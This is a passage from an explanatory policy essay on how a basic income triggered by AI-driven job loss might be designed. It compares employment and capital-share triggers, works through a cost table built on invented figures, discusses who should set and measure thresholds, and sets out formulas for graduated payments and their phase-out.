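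Anthropic wants governments to watch participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share alongside unemployment, but it sets no thresholds for these other measures. In three of these four futures, its response would therefore depend on an official deciding that they looked bad enough.

A rule could instead use the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. This share falls whether people are unemployed or have stopped looking for work, and an ageing population affects it much less than it affects overall participation. However, it would not capture falling wages, and it could fall even when people are better off. Dynan and colleagues mention a future in which AI raises many people's earnings and they choose to work less, which would call for hardly any change in policy. Surveys can help distinguish people who choose not to work from those who want a job, because the Bureau of Labor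 Statistics already asks people outside the labour force whether they want one.

The capital trigger detects two of the lasting changes, but it could also give a false alarm if firms spend more on chips that wear out quickly. A law could avoid this by subtracting the cost of replacing equipment before calculating capital's share.

### The cost of starting too early or too late

Suppose unemployment is rising, and a government must choose between starting a basic income of $15,000 a year now and waiting three years to see whether jobs return. The costs that follow are invented.

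If jobs return, starting payments now reduces output by $450 billion over the three years, because the payments and the taxes that fund them lead people to work less. If jobs stay scarce, the loss is $150 billion, because other people want the jobs that recipients leave. Waiting does no harm if jobs return. If they don't, 10 million people go without $15,000 a year for three years, a total of $450 billion. If each dollar would have been worth three times as much to them as to the taxpayers who keep it, the net harm is $900 billion.

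| | Jobs return | Jobs stay scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | $450 billion (false alarm) | $150 billion |
| Wait three years | $0 | $900 billion (late start) |

Waiting costs $750 billion more than starting now if jobs stay scarce, and $450 billion less if they return. Starting now is better on average if the chance of lasting scarcity is greater than

450 ÷ (450 + 750) = 37.5%

A government therefore does not need to be sure, or even to think lasting scarcity more likely than not.

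Other support during the wait weakens the case for starting payments now. If targeted benefits prevented half the harm, a late start would cost $450 billion instead of $900 billion, and starting now would be justified only if the chance of lasting scarcity exceeded 60%. Targeted support also needs no national trigger, because each person's payment starts when their own income falls and stops when they find work. This is a strong reason to repair unemployment insurance and extend it to people with no work record before debating the threshold for a basic income. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* likewise treats uncertainty about AI as no excuse for failing to help workers today.

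A smaller initial payment would be justified at a lower chance of lasting job scarcity. Economists often assume that the output lost to a tax grows with the square of its rate, so halving the payment, and with it the tax rate, would cut the lost output to about a quarter. If the smaller payment prevented half the harm of a late start, it would be worth starting once the chance of lasting job scarcity passed about 21%, assuming no other support.

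The two-by-two table leaves out some effects of starting by mistake and of starting late. A government that starts a basic income by mistake may find it hard to stop. If it mistook a recession for job loss from AI, though, the extra spending may save some jobs. A late start can do damage that back payments would not repair, such as the loss of a home. It may also leave owners of capital powerful enough to block some policies.

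### Who would set the threshold and measure it

AI companies have proposed the best-known thresholds, and they have a lot of money at stake. A company that expected to pay a new tax to fund a basic income would prefer a threshold that was rarely met. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that OpenAI's ideas deserve serious attention, but the conversation should not "end with the same company that started it".

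An elected legislature has a better claim to choose the number that triggers payments, because the choice depends on how much people care about each kind of mistake. A statistical agency could then measure the figure without having any say over the payment. Anthropic proposes creating a small government unit to track AI's spread through the economy and flag early signs of trouble, and requiring AI companies and other firms to report how they use AI and how it affects their workers. These reports could help officials understand what is happening, but they would be a poor basis for the trigger, because firms would be supplying the figures that determined whether they paid more tax.

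Governments can pressure statistical agencies. In August 2025 President Donald Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report and, without offering evidence, accused the agency of rigging the figures. A trigger that released trillions of dollars would make such pressure more tempting. A law could require two independent sources, such as the household survey and payroll tax records, to agree before payments start, though waiting for both would delay the payments.

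The Bureau usually publishes the unemployment rate within about a week of the end of the month. Capital's share of income comes out quarterly, with a delay of about two months, and later revisions can move it back across a threshold. The Bureau never published an unemployment rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown had prevented it from carrying out the survey. The rule itself can cause a much longer delay than the statistics, such as two years if it requires unemployment to stay high for that long.

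A later Congress can repeal even a carefully written trigger or refuse to fund it. A trigger's main advantage is that payments start by default, without politicians having to agree first as they must today.

### Payments that rise gradually

With a single threshold, a tiny difference in the data can decide whether everyone receives $12,000 or nothing. The monthly unemployment rate has a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, so the Bureau cannot reliably tell 9.9% from 10.1%.

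A payment that rises gradually avoids this cliff. For example, a law might pay every adult $600 a year for each percentage point by which employment among people aged 25 to 54 fell below 80%:

yearly payment = $600 × (80 − percentage of 25–54-year-olds with a job)

The payment would be zero at 80% or above, $6,000 at 70% and $12,000 at 60%. An error of 0.2 points would change it by only $120. Nobody would have to identify the moment when jobs became scarce, which is useful because there may be no such moment.

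Payments phased in gradually would be too small for people who lost their jobs early. At 70% employment, someone without work would receive $6,000 a year, about half of what Andrew Yang proposed. People in this position would also need targeted support, at least until the universal payment was large enough to live on.

Korinek and Juelfs's proposal would also change payments gradually, but in line with income from sources other than work. A payment that started at $1,000 a year would reach $1,700 in the scenario with falling wages and about $1,760 in the one with permanent displacement. It would rise where a payment based on the employment formula would not, though by far too little to replace a wage. The two formulas could be combined, with one part of the payment sharing the gains from AI and the other making up for missing jobs.

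### Whether payments should stop when jobs return

If job scarcity is the reason for a payment, the payment should shrink when jobs come back. People who think everyone is owed a share of inherited wealth would keep it regardless. A law should make clear which kind of payment it creates, because recipients will plan around it. Someone may leave a bad job, start a business or begin a three-year degree expecting the money to continue.

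OpenAI's plan to phase out support when conditions stabilise could end payments too soon, since unemployment can stabilise at 12%. A better rule would phase out support only after employment had returned to a set level and stayed there for, say, a year.

The payments would affect the employment rate used to decide when they start and stop. In the OpenResearch trial, $1,000 a month reduced the share of recipients with a job by about four percentage points. Suppose a country starts paying that much when employment among 25–54-year-olds drops below 75%, and stops when it rises above 75%. If the payments lower employment by four points, they will continue until the job market is strong enough to employ 79% without them. The effect would probably be smaller while jobs were scarce, because other people would take the jobs that recipients left, but it would grow as employment recovered towards the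 level at which payments stop.

The gradual formula has the same problem in a milder form. If machines reduced employment to 70%, the $6,000 payment would lead some people to stop working. That would raise the payment and cause a few more to stop. If the effect were as large as in the trial, the payment would settle at around $7,500. A government could allow for this by choosing a lower rate than $600 per point, or by counting only jobless people who say they want work.

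Cutting the payment slowly would give people time to adjust. A law might limit reductions to a tenth of the payment each year, so that a good year followed by a bad one did not leave people without support. It should probably also require a check of wages before any cut. If the jobs that came back paid half as much as the old ones, employment could return to normal while many workers still could not live on their wages.
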